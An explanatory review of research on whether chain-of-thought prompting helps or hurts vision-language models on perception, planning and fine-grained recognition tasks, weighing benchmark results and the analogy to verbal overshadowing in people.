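# How chain-of-thought prompting affects vision-language models on perception, planning and fine-grained tasks

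## What is being compared: models, prompts and kinds of task

Vision-language models (VLMs) are AI models that take images and text as input and write text. People use them to answer questions about photographs, charts, maps and screenshots. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning steps, called the rationale, before its answer. Direct answering means asking for the answer alone. Researchers first developed CoT prompting for text-only language models, where it brought large gains on mathematical word problems, and began applying it to questions about images in 2023. With images, it raises accuracy on some tasks and lowers it on others, and researchers still disagree about why.

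### From an image to an answer

Most current VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a small connecting network, and a language model that writes the text. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an open model used in many CoT experiments. Its encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. The connecting network joins the vectors of every four neighbouring patches end to end and projects the result to the size of the language model's word vectors. Each output is a visual token that represents 28 by 28 pixels of the image.

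Some models compress images more than others. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896 by 896 image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens. Qwen2.5-VL's scheme would produce 1,024 tokens for the same image.

The language model receives the visual tokens and the text of the question as one sequence. (A text token is a word or a piece of one.) From there it writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given everything in the sequence so far, picks one, appends it and starts again. For an image $I$, a question $q$ and an output $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

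$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid I, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid I, q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each word the model writes becomes input for the next. Suppose the question is whether a cup is closer to the camera than a box. Under direct answering, the answer depends on the visual tokens and the question. If the model first writes "the cup is in front of the box", the answer also depends on that sentence. A written relation is a statement like this one, about how objects in the image are related.

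The sentence adds no information about the scene, because the model produced it from the same image and question, but it can still change the answer. A correct sentence may save the model from working everything out in one step. A false one stays in the sequence next to the image and biases the model towards the wrong answer. The model can write a correction later, but it normally cannot delete what it wrote.

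### The two prompts

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, write the two conditions compactly. With $M$ for the model, $r$ for the rationale and $a$ for the answer, they are:

- direct answering: $a = M(I, p_d, q)$
- CoT prompting: $(r, a) = M(I, p_c, q)$

Direct and chain-of-thought prompting use the same image and question and differ only in the instruction. An example of the direct instruction, $p_d$, is "Please generate the answer directly." An example of the chain-of-thought instruction, $p_c$, begins "Please first think about the reasoning process as an internal monologue" and then asks for the final answer.

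Studies differ in how they extract the final answer, and this matters for the comparison. Jin and colleagues had the models put their answers in a marked box. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, used a stricter method. For CoT, Zhang added "Let's think step by step", let the model write up to 512 tokens, then appended "Answer: (" and checked which option letter had the higher probability. For direct answering, the same words came straight after the question. This method prevents answers from being lost in the formatting and keeps the model from writing out any reasoning in the direct condition.

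Giving a CoT prompt to an ordinary model is different from using a reasoning model, which developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to write long rationales by default. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes separate post-training for "non-thinking" and "thinking" variants, with the thinking variant learning from examples that contain long written reasoning. The two variants share an architecture but have different weights. A difference in their benchmark scores could come from the rationale the thinking variant writes or from its extra training, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

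Researchers have two partial ways around this. They can compare reasoning models with the ordinary model they were trained from. The eight open reasoning models tested in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) all started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so they at least share a baseline. Researchers can also keep the weights fixed and remove the rationale, as Zhang did with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. This isolates the effect of the rationale, but a model that was always trained to reason first may be at an unfair disadvantage when it has to answer without reasoning.

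### Three kinds of task

In a perception task, the model must read the answer off the image, for example by counting, locating or judging depth. Jin and colleagues give the example "How many different items are there in the image?", asked about a rendered scene with nine objects. Under CoT prompting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote a numbered list of only seven objects, starting with a purple bicycle and a yellow car, and answered 7.

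Fine-grained recognition means telling apart categories that differ in subtle visual detail, such as bird species, aircraft variants or similar faces. A typical question is "Is this a downy woodpecker or a hairy woodpecker?" The two birds have nearly the same plumage and differ mainly in body size and bill length.

Verbal planning means working out a sequence of steps in words, given a goal and a situation. The Qwen Team gives this example from the training data for Qwen3-VL: "What should I move first to reach the book behind the monitor?"

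Real benchmarks seldom separate these kinds of task. To answer the question about the book, a model has to see what stands in the way before it can plan anything. One of Jin and colleagues' algorithmic puzzles shows a three-by-three grid of fresh and rotten kiwis and asks how many minutes the rot will take to spread to all of them. The spread is easy to work through in words once the model has read every cell correctly. Another question shows an advertisement with tennis players and asks for a famous man associated with the sport. The model needs perception to recognise tennis and knowledge to pick John McEnroe from the options.

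Benchmark builders' labels don't settle how to classify a task either. Jin and colleagues sort their twelve tasks into "perception" and "reasoning", with the tennis question under perception. Their reasoning tasks include a question about how many objects lie to the northwest of a shop on a map, which is a perception task by the definition above. None of the twelve tasks is about species or faces. An average over their "perception tasks" therefore reflects a particular mixture of tasks and is little guide to how well models identify woodpeckers.

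### Losses, rescues and the net effect

The CoT effect is accuracy with CoT minus accuracy with direct answering on the same questions, in percentage points. A negative number means CoT lowered accuracy.

In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when answering directly. With CoT, it gets 12 of those 80 wrong and 6 of the other 20 right.

| Invented example | Right with CoT | Wrong with CoT |
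|---|---|---|
| Right with direct answering | 68 | 12 |
| Wrong with direct answering | 6 | 14 |

Accuracy goes from 80% to 74%, so the CoT effect is −6 points, although 18 answers changed (12 losses and 6 rescues). A second model with 6 losses and no rescues would also have an effect of −6. But if someone could tell in advance which questions need a rationale, the first model could reach 86%, while the second could not exceed the 80% it gets by answering directly.

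Real data look more like the first case. Zhang gave seven open VLMs three sets of questions about which of two overlapping shapes is in front, and counted 3,014 losses and 2,502 rescues. InternVL3-8B had 449 losses and 453 rescues, so the net effect of chain-of-thought on its score was almost zero, even though about 900 of its roughly 2,800 answers changed. Molmo-7B-D had 541 losses and 159 rescues.

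Some of this churn is probably guesswork. The questions have two options, so a model that is guessing can easily switch answers when the prompt changes. Zhang's models always chose the most probable next token, which rules out random sampling as a cause there. Jin and colleagues did use random sampling, with one attempt per question, so some of their losses and rescues would appear even if they ran the same prompt twice. Most of their tasks have only 200 questions, so each question is worth half a percentage point. Their averages over 14 ordinary models are much more trustworthy than the figure for any single model on a single task.

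### How the method moved from text to images

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoT prompting in its current form. The prompt includes a few worked examples, usually eight, each with the steps written out before the answer. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. In one control, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as ordinary prompting, so the gain on these problems came from writing the actual steps before the answer.

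In Wei and colleagues' original experiments, chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. On problems that needed a single step, the method helped very little or made results worse. Wei and colleagues nonetheless thought it might in principle apply to "any task that humans can solve via language". One of their examples was already a small planning task, in which a robot has to bring someone a snack that isn't a fruit.

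Two years later, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, examined which text tasks benefit from CoT. They collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. CoT improved performance by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve by manipulating symbols), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% without CoT and 56.8% with it. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a large multi-subject exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the output.

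Sprague and colleagues also split the work on mathematics and logic problems into "planning" and "execution". By planning they mean translating the question into a program or a set of formulas, which is narrower than verbal planning. CoT helped mostly with execution, and ordinary software running the same plan usually did better than CoT. They left planning over long sequences of actions almost entirely out of their experiments, so their result doesn't show whether CoT helps there.

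The first attempt at CoT with images, *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), began with a small text-only model trained on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, many of which come with a picture. The model got 81.63% right when it answered directly and 69.32% when it wrote the rationale first, an effect of −12.3 points. On a question about whether two magnets would attract or repel, the model had no access to the picture, wrote that two south poles faced each other, and drew the wrong conclusion from a correct rule. The researchers found invented details like this in 56% of the 50 errors they sampled. When they gave the model image features and split the rationale and the answer into separate stages, accuracy rose to 85.31%. This is encouraging, but the gain over direct answering isn't a clean CoT effect, because the model that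 answered directly had no image features.

The best early evidence that CoT helps VLMs comes from *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They tested OpenAI's GPT-4V on Winoground, which has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The model has to match the captions to the images. The CoT prompt told it to describe the relevant image information before answering. With CoT, accuracy at choosing the right caption for an image rose from 69.25% to 75.25% (+6.0 points), and accuracy at choosing the right image for a caption rose from 46.25% to 68.75% (+22.5). The share of examples with every match correct rose from 39.25% to 58.75%, a gain of 19.5 points (the 50% improvement that Wu and colleagues report is the relative change). Two weaker open VLMs also improved on the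 caption task, though one had started at chance and the other below it.

Wu and colleagues thought that describing the image makes the decision easier by turning visual signals into text, which language models handle best. One of their follow-up tests fits this explanation. They gave GPT-4V's descriptions to GPT-4, which had no access to the images, and had it reason its way to a caption. It got 78.75% right, against 80.00% for GPT-4V with both the image and the description. On Winoground, then, the descriptions contained nearly all the information needed to answer. But the benchmark makes this unusually likely, because the two images in each pair differ, by design, in a way that a short caption can express.

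## The view that the effect depends on whether the steps can be put in words

CoT worked well on Winoground because a short description of each image contained nearly everything GPT-4V needed. Jin and colleagues, among others, similarly expect CoT to help on images in general when a model can work through the problem in text after reading the image, and to add nothing or do harm when the hard part is perceiving the image.

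On this view, CoT helps a lot when an equation or a chain of rules remains after the model has looked at the image, because the model does not have to work everything out in one step. If the question is which of two lines is longer, no such steps remain. The model makes the same judgement from the same visual tokens with or without a rationale, and writing one only adds chances to state something false. The view extends to images what Sprague and colleagues found for text, where CoT helped mainly when there were symbols to manipulate.

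*Position* (2025) takes the negative half of this view further. It introduces the Turing Eye Test, a benchmark of tasks that are hard to put into words, and argues that no amount of text-only reasoning can repair a perceptual failure on them. The view can hold without this stronger claim, because CoT could work poorly on perception tasks on average and still help with some of them.

### Gains and losses across twelve types of task

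Jin and colleagues have the broadest evidence. They tested 14 ordinary models, from the small Gemma-3-4B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 12 types of task under both prompts.

| Type of task | Benchmark (number of questions) | Average CoT effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MathVerse (200) | +6.1 |
| Multi-image reasoning | MUIRBench (200) | +4.9 |
| Science | MMMU (200) | +2.9 |
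| Logic puzzles | PuzzleVQA (200) | gains in larger models, often losses in smaller ones |
| Algorithmic puzzles | AlgoPuzzleVQA (200) | gains in larger models, often losses in smaller ones |
| Knowledge-based questions | A-OKVQA (200) | −3.3 |
| Visual grounding | RefCOCO (150), RefCOCOg (150) | −4.6 |
| Object counting | Super-CLEVR (200) | −4.8 |

Visual grounding means finding the part of an image that a phrase describes and giving the coordinates of a box around it. The other four types were general evaluation, reading text in images, checking whether a model describes things that aren't there (hallucination) and spatial reasoning. Jin and colleagues don't highlight an average change for any of these four.

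These numbers are modest, but the top of the table is convincing because almost every model gained in mathematics, science and multi-image reasoning, so one or two unusual models can't be responsible. The losses on perception tasks have some support from *MME-CoT* (2025), an earlier benchmark of reasoning in VLMs, which also found that CoT interfered with most models on such tasks.

One MathVerse problem illustrates this view. Four angles on a straight line measure x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2 degrees, and the question asks for x. Without CoT, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 168. With CoT, it wrote that the angles add up to 180, put the fractions over 12 to get 15x/12 = 180, and reached the correct answer, 144. Once it had read the diagram, the remaining steps were algebra. Models could also put their steps in words on multi-image questions, where they tended to describe each image in turn and then reason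 from the descriptions.

By contrast, when asked a grounding question about a "pink shirt", InternVL3-38B wrote that the person in the shirt stands on the right and that the box should reach from the top of the head to the bottom of the trousers. It then gave four coordinates. Nothing in the rationale connects those landmarks to the coordinates, so the model still had to estimate the coordinates from the image, as it would have without the rationale.

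Two of the rows fit the view less well. Knowledge-based questions should suit verbal reasoning, since facts about the world are easy to put in words, yet they lose 3.3 points. On logic and algorithmic puzzles, larger models gain and smaller ones lose. Jin and colleagues point out that these puzzles depend more on reasoning about visual information, but that alone doesn't explain why larger models gain. Larger models may read the image more accurately, or they may reason better once they have read it. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern on tasks without images, so better reasoning is probably at least part of the explanation.

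Size doesn't fully explain the effect either. One logic puzzle shows a hexagon containing the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1, 9 and a question mark. GPT-4o answered 3 directly, which is correct (6 and 4, 1 and 9, and 7 and 3 each add up to 10). With CoT, it read all five numbers correctly, then tried opposite pairs, sums of three and averages. It concluded that the missing number was 6, but answered 8. Every step was easy to write down, but the model never wrote the right one.

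### Reasoning models and the models behind them

Jin and colleagues also compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on, using five open pairs and one commercial pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version. The open reasoning models were only slightly better on average. Jin and colleagues suspect this is because developers trained them mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers, which did little for other skills.

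Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did much better, beating its base model across the reasoning tasks and by 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles. Some of the gap may come from its extra training rather than from the rationales.

On the same 200 algorithmic puzzles, small models often lost accuracy when they reasoned in writing, while a commercial reasoning model did far better than its base model. This is harder to explain if the effect depends only on the task. A defender of the view can reply that the task determines whether written reasoning could help, and the model's skill determines whether it does. That is reasonable, but it means one can't predict from the task alone whether written reasoning will help or hurt.

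### Seeing steps and working-out steps

If the view is right, it should be possible to break a problem into steps of both kinds. Jin and colleagues tried this with mathematics and logic problems, using OpenAI's o4-mini to write sub-questions, called probes, for each problem. A visual probe asks for an intermediate step that requires the image, such as determining whether two triangles are similar. A textual probe asks for a step that doesn't, such as solving an equation derived from the diagram. GPT-4.1 then filtered the probes, and the researchers checked 400 by hand, judging 93.0% of the mathematical probes and 88.5% of the logical ones correct.

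Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual probes than on the textual ones. In both mathematics and logic, accuracy on the visual probes also tracked accuracy on the full problems more closely than textual-probe accuracy did. Jin and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes on logic puzzles and found that over 80% were failures of visual reasoning, in which a model identified the right things but drew the wrong conclusion about them.

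A separate analysis also supports this view. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced EMMA, a benchmark of 2,788 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and coding, in *Can MLLMs Reason in Multimodality?* They classified 106 errors that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 made on the mathematics and coding questions. Of these, 53% were errors in visual reasoning, 30% were errors in perception, and only 9% were errors in textual reasoning, such as a slip in a calculation.

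So models are weaker at the visual steps, and those steps limit their performance. This is good evidence about where the difficulty lies but only indirect evidence about CoT, because Jin and colleagues didn't compare the two prompts on the probes themselves. That comparison would have directly tested the view, which implies that CoT should help a lot on textual probes and little on visual ones. The difference in correlations is also hard to interpret, because if most models do well on the textual probes, their scores there vary less, which alone would tend to weaken the correlation.

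### Different questions about the same objects

Comparing results across benchmarks makes it hard to isolate the effect of the reasoning steps. MathVerse and Super-CLEVR, for example, also differ in their images, answer formats and difficulty. BedBench, a benchmark from October 2026, avoids much of this problem by asking different questions about the same computer-generated objects. Each object consists of 10 to 15 connected cubes and is shown to the model from two opposite sides. The program that generates the objects also provides the exact answer to every question.

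BedBench's developers tested twelve open models from four families (Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, GLM and Kimi), with five runs per condition. They compared a "non-thinking" mode with a "thinking" mode that allowed 1,024 tokens of reasoning. These are six of the thirteen tasks, with average accuracy in per cent (the effects come from unrounded averages):

| Question | Non-thinking | Thinking | Effect, in points |
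|---|---|---|---|
| How many distinct colours are there? | 27.1 | 41.0 | +13.9 |
| Does the object fit in this container? | 58.8 | 72.6 | +13.8 |
| How many blocks of each colour are there? | 0.7 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Which colours are most common? | 14.0 | 13.6 | −0.4 |
| How many floors are visible? | 55.8 | 48.4 | −7.4 |
| How many blocks are there in total? | 29.2 | 20.2 | −8.9 |

Across all thirteen tasks the average effect was only +0.9 points, so an overall score would have hidden nearly everything of interest.

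Counting colours and counting blocks contrast sharply, though both are counting tasks. When a model counts colours, it can name a colour, check whether that colour is already on its list, and add one if it isn't. The written list spares the model from having to keep track of what it has seen. Similarly, to decide whether an object fits in a container, the model can write down the object's three dimensions, sort them, and compare them with the container's. The BedBench paper calls operations like these verbalizable steps, meaning intermediate steps that a model can write out. A useful further condition is that the written step must keep whatever the answer depends on. "Red, blue, green" keeps everything needed to count colours, but "one block in the middle, one at the back" doesn't keep enough to tell whether a block seen from the front is the same one seen from behind.

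*Can machines reason non-verbally?* (2026) makes the related point that visual reasoning in general often involves "implicit, non-discrete intermediate steps". A person judging how a shape would look from behind doesn't work through a series of statements that someone else could check one by one.

The main reason to be careful with the BedBench numbers is that its thinking condition changed the prompt as well as the mode. In thinking mode, the models were also told how to break each task down, while the non-thinking prompt was short and had no such guidance. Some of the 13.9-point gain may therefore come from the instructions. BedBench also tested longer reasoning by raising the token budget for its two largest models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The results suggest that the length of the rationale mattered less than the change of mode and prompt. On counting colours, accuracy went from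 49.0% without thinking to 56.7% with 1,024 tokens, 59.2% with 2,048 and 58.6% with 4,096.

Reasoning could lower accuracy on total block counts by leading models away from good default guesses, without making them see any worse. Always giving the most common answer would score 34.0% on that question, compared with the models' average of 29.2% without thinking, so part of their direct accuracy may come from such guesses. One model, Kimi-VL-A3B, also broke down on several tasks in thinking mode, and leaving it out shrinks the drop from 8.9 points to 6.9.

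A score of 0.7% on counting the blocks of each colour can't fall much further, so this task couldn't have shown harm even if reasoning did some. The scoring is also strict, since one wrong number makes the whole answer wrong. But reasoning made little difference to the average error per colour either, which fell from 0.80 blocks to 0.74. People got 93.3% of these questions completely right, and the best model got 7.2%.

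### When writing the steps down isn't enough

The counts of each colour are an awkward case for this view, because they are easy to put in words, as in "two red, one blue, three green". BedBench even split the task into twelve separate questions, one for each colour in the palette. On their own, these small, easily worded steps barely raised accuracy on the colours that were present, from 32.5% to 33.2%.

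What did help was making the blocks easier to see. The developers redrew each object as a set of flat, separate tiles in the same colours and numbers. Qwen3.5-27B, with thinking off, went from 3.0% to 52.4% correct, and most of its remaining mistakes came from calling gold tiles yellow. So the trouble was in reading a solid object from two pictures. The developers also hand-labelled 65 rationales from different models and found misreadings of the image in 42 of the 44 that ended in a wrong answer. (They had only summaries of the reasoning for some of the commercial models, and a rationale doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.)

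The best evidence that chain-of-thought helps when the steps can be put in words comes from another of their experiments. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 800 examples of counting blocks by colour, which raised its accuracy on that task from 3.0% to 68.6%. Then they asked it which colours were most common. It got 35.0% right from the images, and 74.2% when they gave it only its own earlier counts as text. When those counts were exactly right, it got 99.4%.

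A little arithmetic makes the view more precise. Let $r$ be the chance that a model writes down the facts it needs correctly, $s$ its accuracy when the written facts are right, $g$ its accuracy when they are wrong, and $d$ its accuracy when it answers directly. If the model relies on what it wrote, then

$$\text{CoT effect} = r\,s + (1 - r)\,g - d$$

For the trained model, $r = 0.686$, $s = 0.994$ and $d = 0.350$, and the overall score of 74.2% implies that $g$ is about 0.19. The effect is 0.682 + 0.060 − 0.350 = 0.392, or 39.2 points. The counts and the final question were asked in separate stages, so this only approximates an ordinary CoT prompt. But it shows that the view involves two conditions. Working in text has to beat answering directly, which depends on $s$ and $d$, and the model has to get the facts into text, which depends on $r$. Before the extra training, $r$ was 0.03, too low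 for any skill at reasoning from the counts to make up for.

### A prediction or a label?

This view can easily explain any result, because the steps can be called verbalizable if CoT helps and not verbalizable if it hurts. Counting, for example, has been explained in both ways. Jin and colleagues treated it as a perception task and suggested that the extra steps are unnecessary or distracting. Hao and colleagues classed questions that require counting in several stages as well suited to language, because words can describe where objects are relative to one another. They pointed to the closed models, which generally gained from CoT on these questions, but all but one of the open models scored lower with it. They contrasted counting with "2D transformation" questions about moving and turning shapes, where CoT lowered the scores of all but one of six models. Both groups offered their explanations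 after seeing the scores, and Hao and colleagues call theirs a conjecture. The BedBench paper also identified its verbalizable steps from rationales for tasks whose results were already known.

For text, Sprague and colleagues had a better marker. Most of the gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response, and anyone can check for one without knowing which answers were right. It is still an imperfect predictor, because some of the signs appear only after the model has started writing. The closest equivalent for images is a filter that Hao and colleagues used to build EMMA, before they compared any prompts. GPT-4o wrote captions for the images in existing benchmarks, and three models then tried each question ten times with the caption but not the image. Hao and colleagues removed any question that at least one model got right five or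 more times. The remaining questions are roughly those that a caption isn't enough to answer.

If the view is right, CoT should do badly on these questions, even in a subject where it usually helps. EMMA's mathematics questions come largely from this filter, with some added pattern puzzles. Hao and colleagues tested seven models on them with both prompts. With CoT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 4.0 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 2.0, while GPT-4o lost 1.7 and the four open models lost between 2.9 and 5.8. The average effect was −2.1 points, against the +6.1 that Jin and colleagues found in mathematics on MathVerse. This fits the view, but the comparison is rough because the two studies share only three models and their questions differ in difficulty. GPT-4o's result is also partly circular, because the filter removed questions that GPT-4o could solve from its own captions. The gains for Claude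 and Gemini also show that CoT doesn't always hurt on questions that fail the caption test.

A cleaner test of the view keeps the reasoning fixed and varies only how much the model must read from the image. *You Only Think Once* (2026) did this with 788 paired MathVerse problems, which present the same facts either in the text or in the diagram. It tested hybrid models, which can answer with or without a long rationale. As more of the facts moved into the diagram, more rationales ran on without reaching an answer, at every model size. In these rationales, the models kept returning to crowded labels and small right-angle marks without seeing them more clearly. This supports the negative half of the view, without the risk that the researchers labeled the tasks after seeing the results. However, the test measures unfinished reasoning, not the CoT effect itself.

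If the medium has to suit the task, models that can draw pictures as part of their reasoning should show the opposite pattern to models that reason in words. *ROVER* (2025), a benchmark for such models, found roughly this pattern. Generated pictures helped on perception tasks and tasks about the physical world, but did little for logic and mathematics. But in *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) built five kinds of multi-step puzzle that people solve by imagining shapes and movements, and found that no form of generated picture reliably beat text alone.

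The experiment with one of these puzzles, Rush Hour, shows that "can be put in words" is ambiguous. The player has to get a red car out of a crowded car park by moving the others. To make the puzzle hard to write down, Zeller and colleagues set the cars at odd angles and off any grid. Working from the image, even the best models fell far behind people, and allowing more reasoning barely changed their accuracy, though GPT-5.1 used 13 times as many tokens on average. But when the researchers described the puzzle in text, giving the size of the car park, the exit, and every car's position, dimensions and direction, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did as well as people. Everything needed to solve the puzzle could be put in words, but the models couldn't produce that description from the image themselves.

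A particular model may be unable to put a step into words even if the step can be verbalized in principle, and training can change what the model can verbalize. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) trained models to write the image coordinates of the objects they mention in their rationales, which substantially improved counting and spatial reasoning. This result conflicts with the version of the view that treats counting as impossible to put into words. It fits a version based on what a given model can reliably write down about a given image, but then which tasks benefit depends partly on how developers have trained their models.

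The second form of the view can be tested. Researchers can write out the facts a question needs and check whether CoT beats direct answering when a model works from that text. They can separately check how often the model gets those facts right from the image. If CoT helps with the text and the model usually gets the facts right, CoT should also help with the image. If it reliably lowered accuracy there, or reliably helped on questions where the model gets the facts wrong, that would be strong evidence against the view. Knowledge-based questions are the obvious place to start, because many of them only require reading an easy picture and recalling a fact. Yet Jin and colleagues' models lost 3.3 points on them with CoT.

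## The view that words lose what was seen: faces, species and other fine-grained recognition

Testing whether CoT depends on verbalizable steps requires writing out the facts a question needs. This may be impossible for some questions, because the image shows a difference that no ordinary description captures. A second explanation for the harm is that a model that describes such an image before answering replaces the detail it needs with words that omit it.

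The description "a black-and-white woodpecker with a white back" fits both the downy and the hairy woodpecker. Bill length would separate them, but "a fairly short bill" helps little unless writer and reader agree on how short that is. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, generalize this by treating language as a compressor. The word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand. The word works because speaker and listener already share an idea of cars, but it leaves out the details of the particular car the speaker saw.

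A VLM differs from a human witness because the visual tokens stay in the sequence while the model writes, so a vague description can't erase them. The view therefore holds only if the description omits the decisive detail and the model then relies on the description when it could have used the image.

### Verbal overshadowing in people

Describing a face or other percept in words can impair later recognition of it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a staged bank robbery. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, some participants spent five minutes describing the robber's face while the others did something else. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight faces that fitted much the same description. Of those who had described him, 38% succeeded, compared with 64% of the others.

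The effect has replicated, at a smaller size. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) collected preregistered replications from many laboratories. With the original timing, people who described the robber were 16% less likely than the control group to select him from the lineup. When they wrote the description straight after the video and waited 20 minutes before the lineup, the gap was 4%. The 95% confidence interval across 31 replications with this second timing was 0.9 to 7.2 points, so even the small effect was probably real. In *Turning the Lens*, Schooler (2014) explained that the second timing came from an error in a protocol he had checked.

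Psychologists still disagree about what causes the effect. The replications found that people who had described the robber more often said he wasn't in the lineup, but did not find that they picked the wrong man more often. That could mean worse memory or more caution. To separate the two, Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018), in *The effects of verbal descriptions on performance in lineups and showups*, added lineups without the culprit. Describing the face after a delay made people worse at telling guilty from innocent. Descriptions written after the delay also included fewer distinctive features and more generic ones. But Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, ran the delayed version on 1,000 younger and 1,000 older adults, and their results fitted greater reluctance to choose anyone. If Schooler's account of an earlier experiment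 is right, reluctance can't fully explain the effect, because it appeared there even without a "not present" option.

*Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* describes two proposed mechanisms for verbal overshadowing. In one, describing a face creates an imperfect verbal version that competes with the visual memory. In the other, describing the face shifts the person from taking in the whole to checking its parts, and this habit carries over into the recognition test. The effect is most likely in people whose perceptual skill exceeds their vocabulary for what they perceive.

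These experiments test memory, and a VLM doesn't have to remember the image. *Let's talk about faces* offers a closer comparison. Pairs of people, each seeing one photograph, talked to decide whether the two photographs showed the same person. They were right 72% of the time, about 10% below people who could see both photographs, so talking conveyed most of the information needed. Afterwards, the participants were slightly worse at comparing faces side by side, although tiredness could explain that.

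### Faces that share one description

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted the bank-robber experiment for VLMs in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. For each of 500 problems, they fixed seven attributes, including race, age group, eye colour and hair type. An image generator then produced two pictures of one person and one picture each of four other people, all with those attributes. The model saw one picture from the pair and had to find the other among five candidates. The CoT prompt added "Let's think step by step". There was no delay before the model chose, and the first picture stayed in its input throughout.

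| Model | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8 | 94.8 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0 | 54.6 | −11.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 51.2 | −12.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0 | 29.6 | −14.4 |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8 | 13.8 | −2.0 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2 | 6.0 | −3.2 |

All six models lost accuracy, though the drop for InternVL2 Llama3 76B was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The two InternVL2 models scored below chance (20%) with both prompts because weaker models often answered that all the pictures showed the same person, so their scores are poor evidence about recognition. The models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the table is useful for understanding the mechanism but not for judging current systems.

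Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with CoT is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the view. All five candidates fitted the same seven-part description, so a model relying only on those attributes would score about 20%. It scored 94.8%, which means it was still using the image after it had written its rationale. Suppose a model falls back on the shared description in a fraction $w$ of problems and otherwise does as well as it does directly, with accuracy $d$. Then

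$$\text{CoT accuracy} = 0.2\,w + (1 - w)\,d$$

$w$ is about 0.04 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.29 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Claude 3 Opus. These estimates are rough, since a real rationale can mention features that the seven attributes leave out, such as a nose or an ear. GPT-4o did this in one published failure, where it compared hairstyles, which were useless by design, and ear shape, and then chose the wrong person.

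The same sketch predicts that falling back on descriptions should do no harm, and might even help, in an easier version of the test where the candidates' descriptions differ. Liu and colleagues ran that version with GPT-4o on 100 problems, and accuracy fell from 61% with direct answering to 32% with CoT. The 29-point loss was more than twice the loss on the faces that shared a description. They take this as a sign that the finding generalises. The result is also the best evidence in the paper against the idea that the loss comes from faces being indescribable, because "an old man with grey hair" would have been enough to rule out many of the wrong answers.

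The harm there must have another cause, possibly that the model confused the order of the pictures while writing out its reasoning. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of pictures and asked whether both showed the same person. Accuracy fell from 72% to 62% with chain-of-thought prompting, so confusion about order can't explain all of the harm, though with only 100 questions the gap could partly be luck. Refusals may also have contributed, since GPT-4o was known to decline some questions about people's faces.

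The other experiments in the paper fit the explanation that describing the input changes how a model does the task. In a text-only task, models saw strings of letters generated by hidden rules and judged whether a new string belonged with them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% with CoT. The task has no visual detail to lose, but judging overall similarity works well on it, and writing a rationale replaces that judgment with a search for explicit rules. Comparing five faces feature by feature could lower accuracy in the same way.

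Liu and colleagues also tested an image task on which people do better by imagining a movement than by reasoning in words. The picture shows two cups of different shapes, one holding water, and the model is asked how full the other must be for the water to reach both rims at the same angle of tilt. On 100 problems, chain-of-thought changed the accuracy of five VLMs by +2, −4, −4, +1 and −8 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that models have no motor experience, so reasoning in words does not hurt them. That is plausible, but the models' accuracy when answering directly was only 35% to 42% with four options, so they had little skill for a rationale to disrupt.

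From these results, Liu and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb, which is to check whether CoT makes models worse at tasks where verbal thinking makes people worse. They explicitly don't claim that people and models work the same way. CoT caused large losses in three of their six tasks, but only two of the six involved images, and CoT worsened performance in only one of those two.

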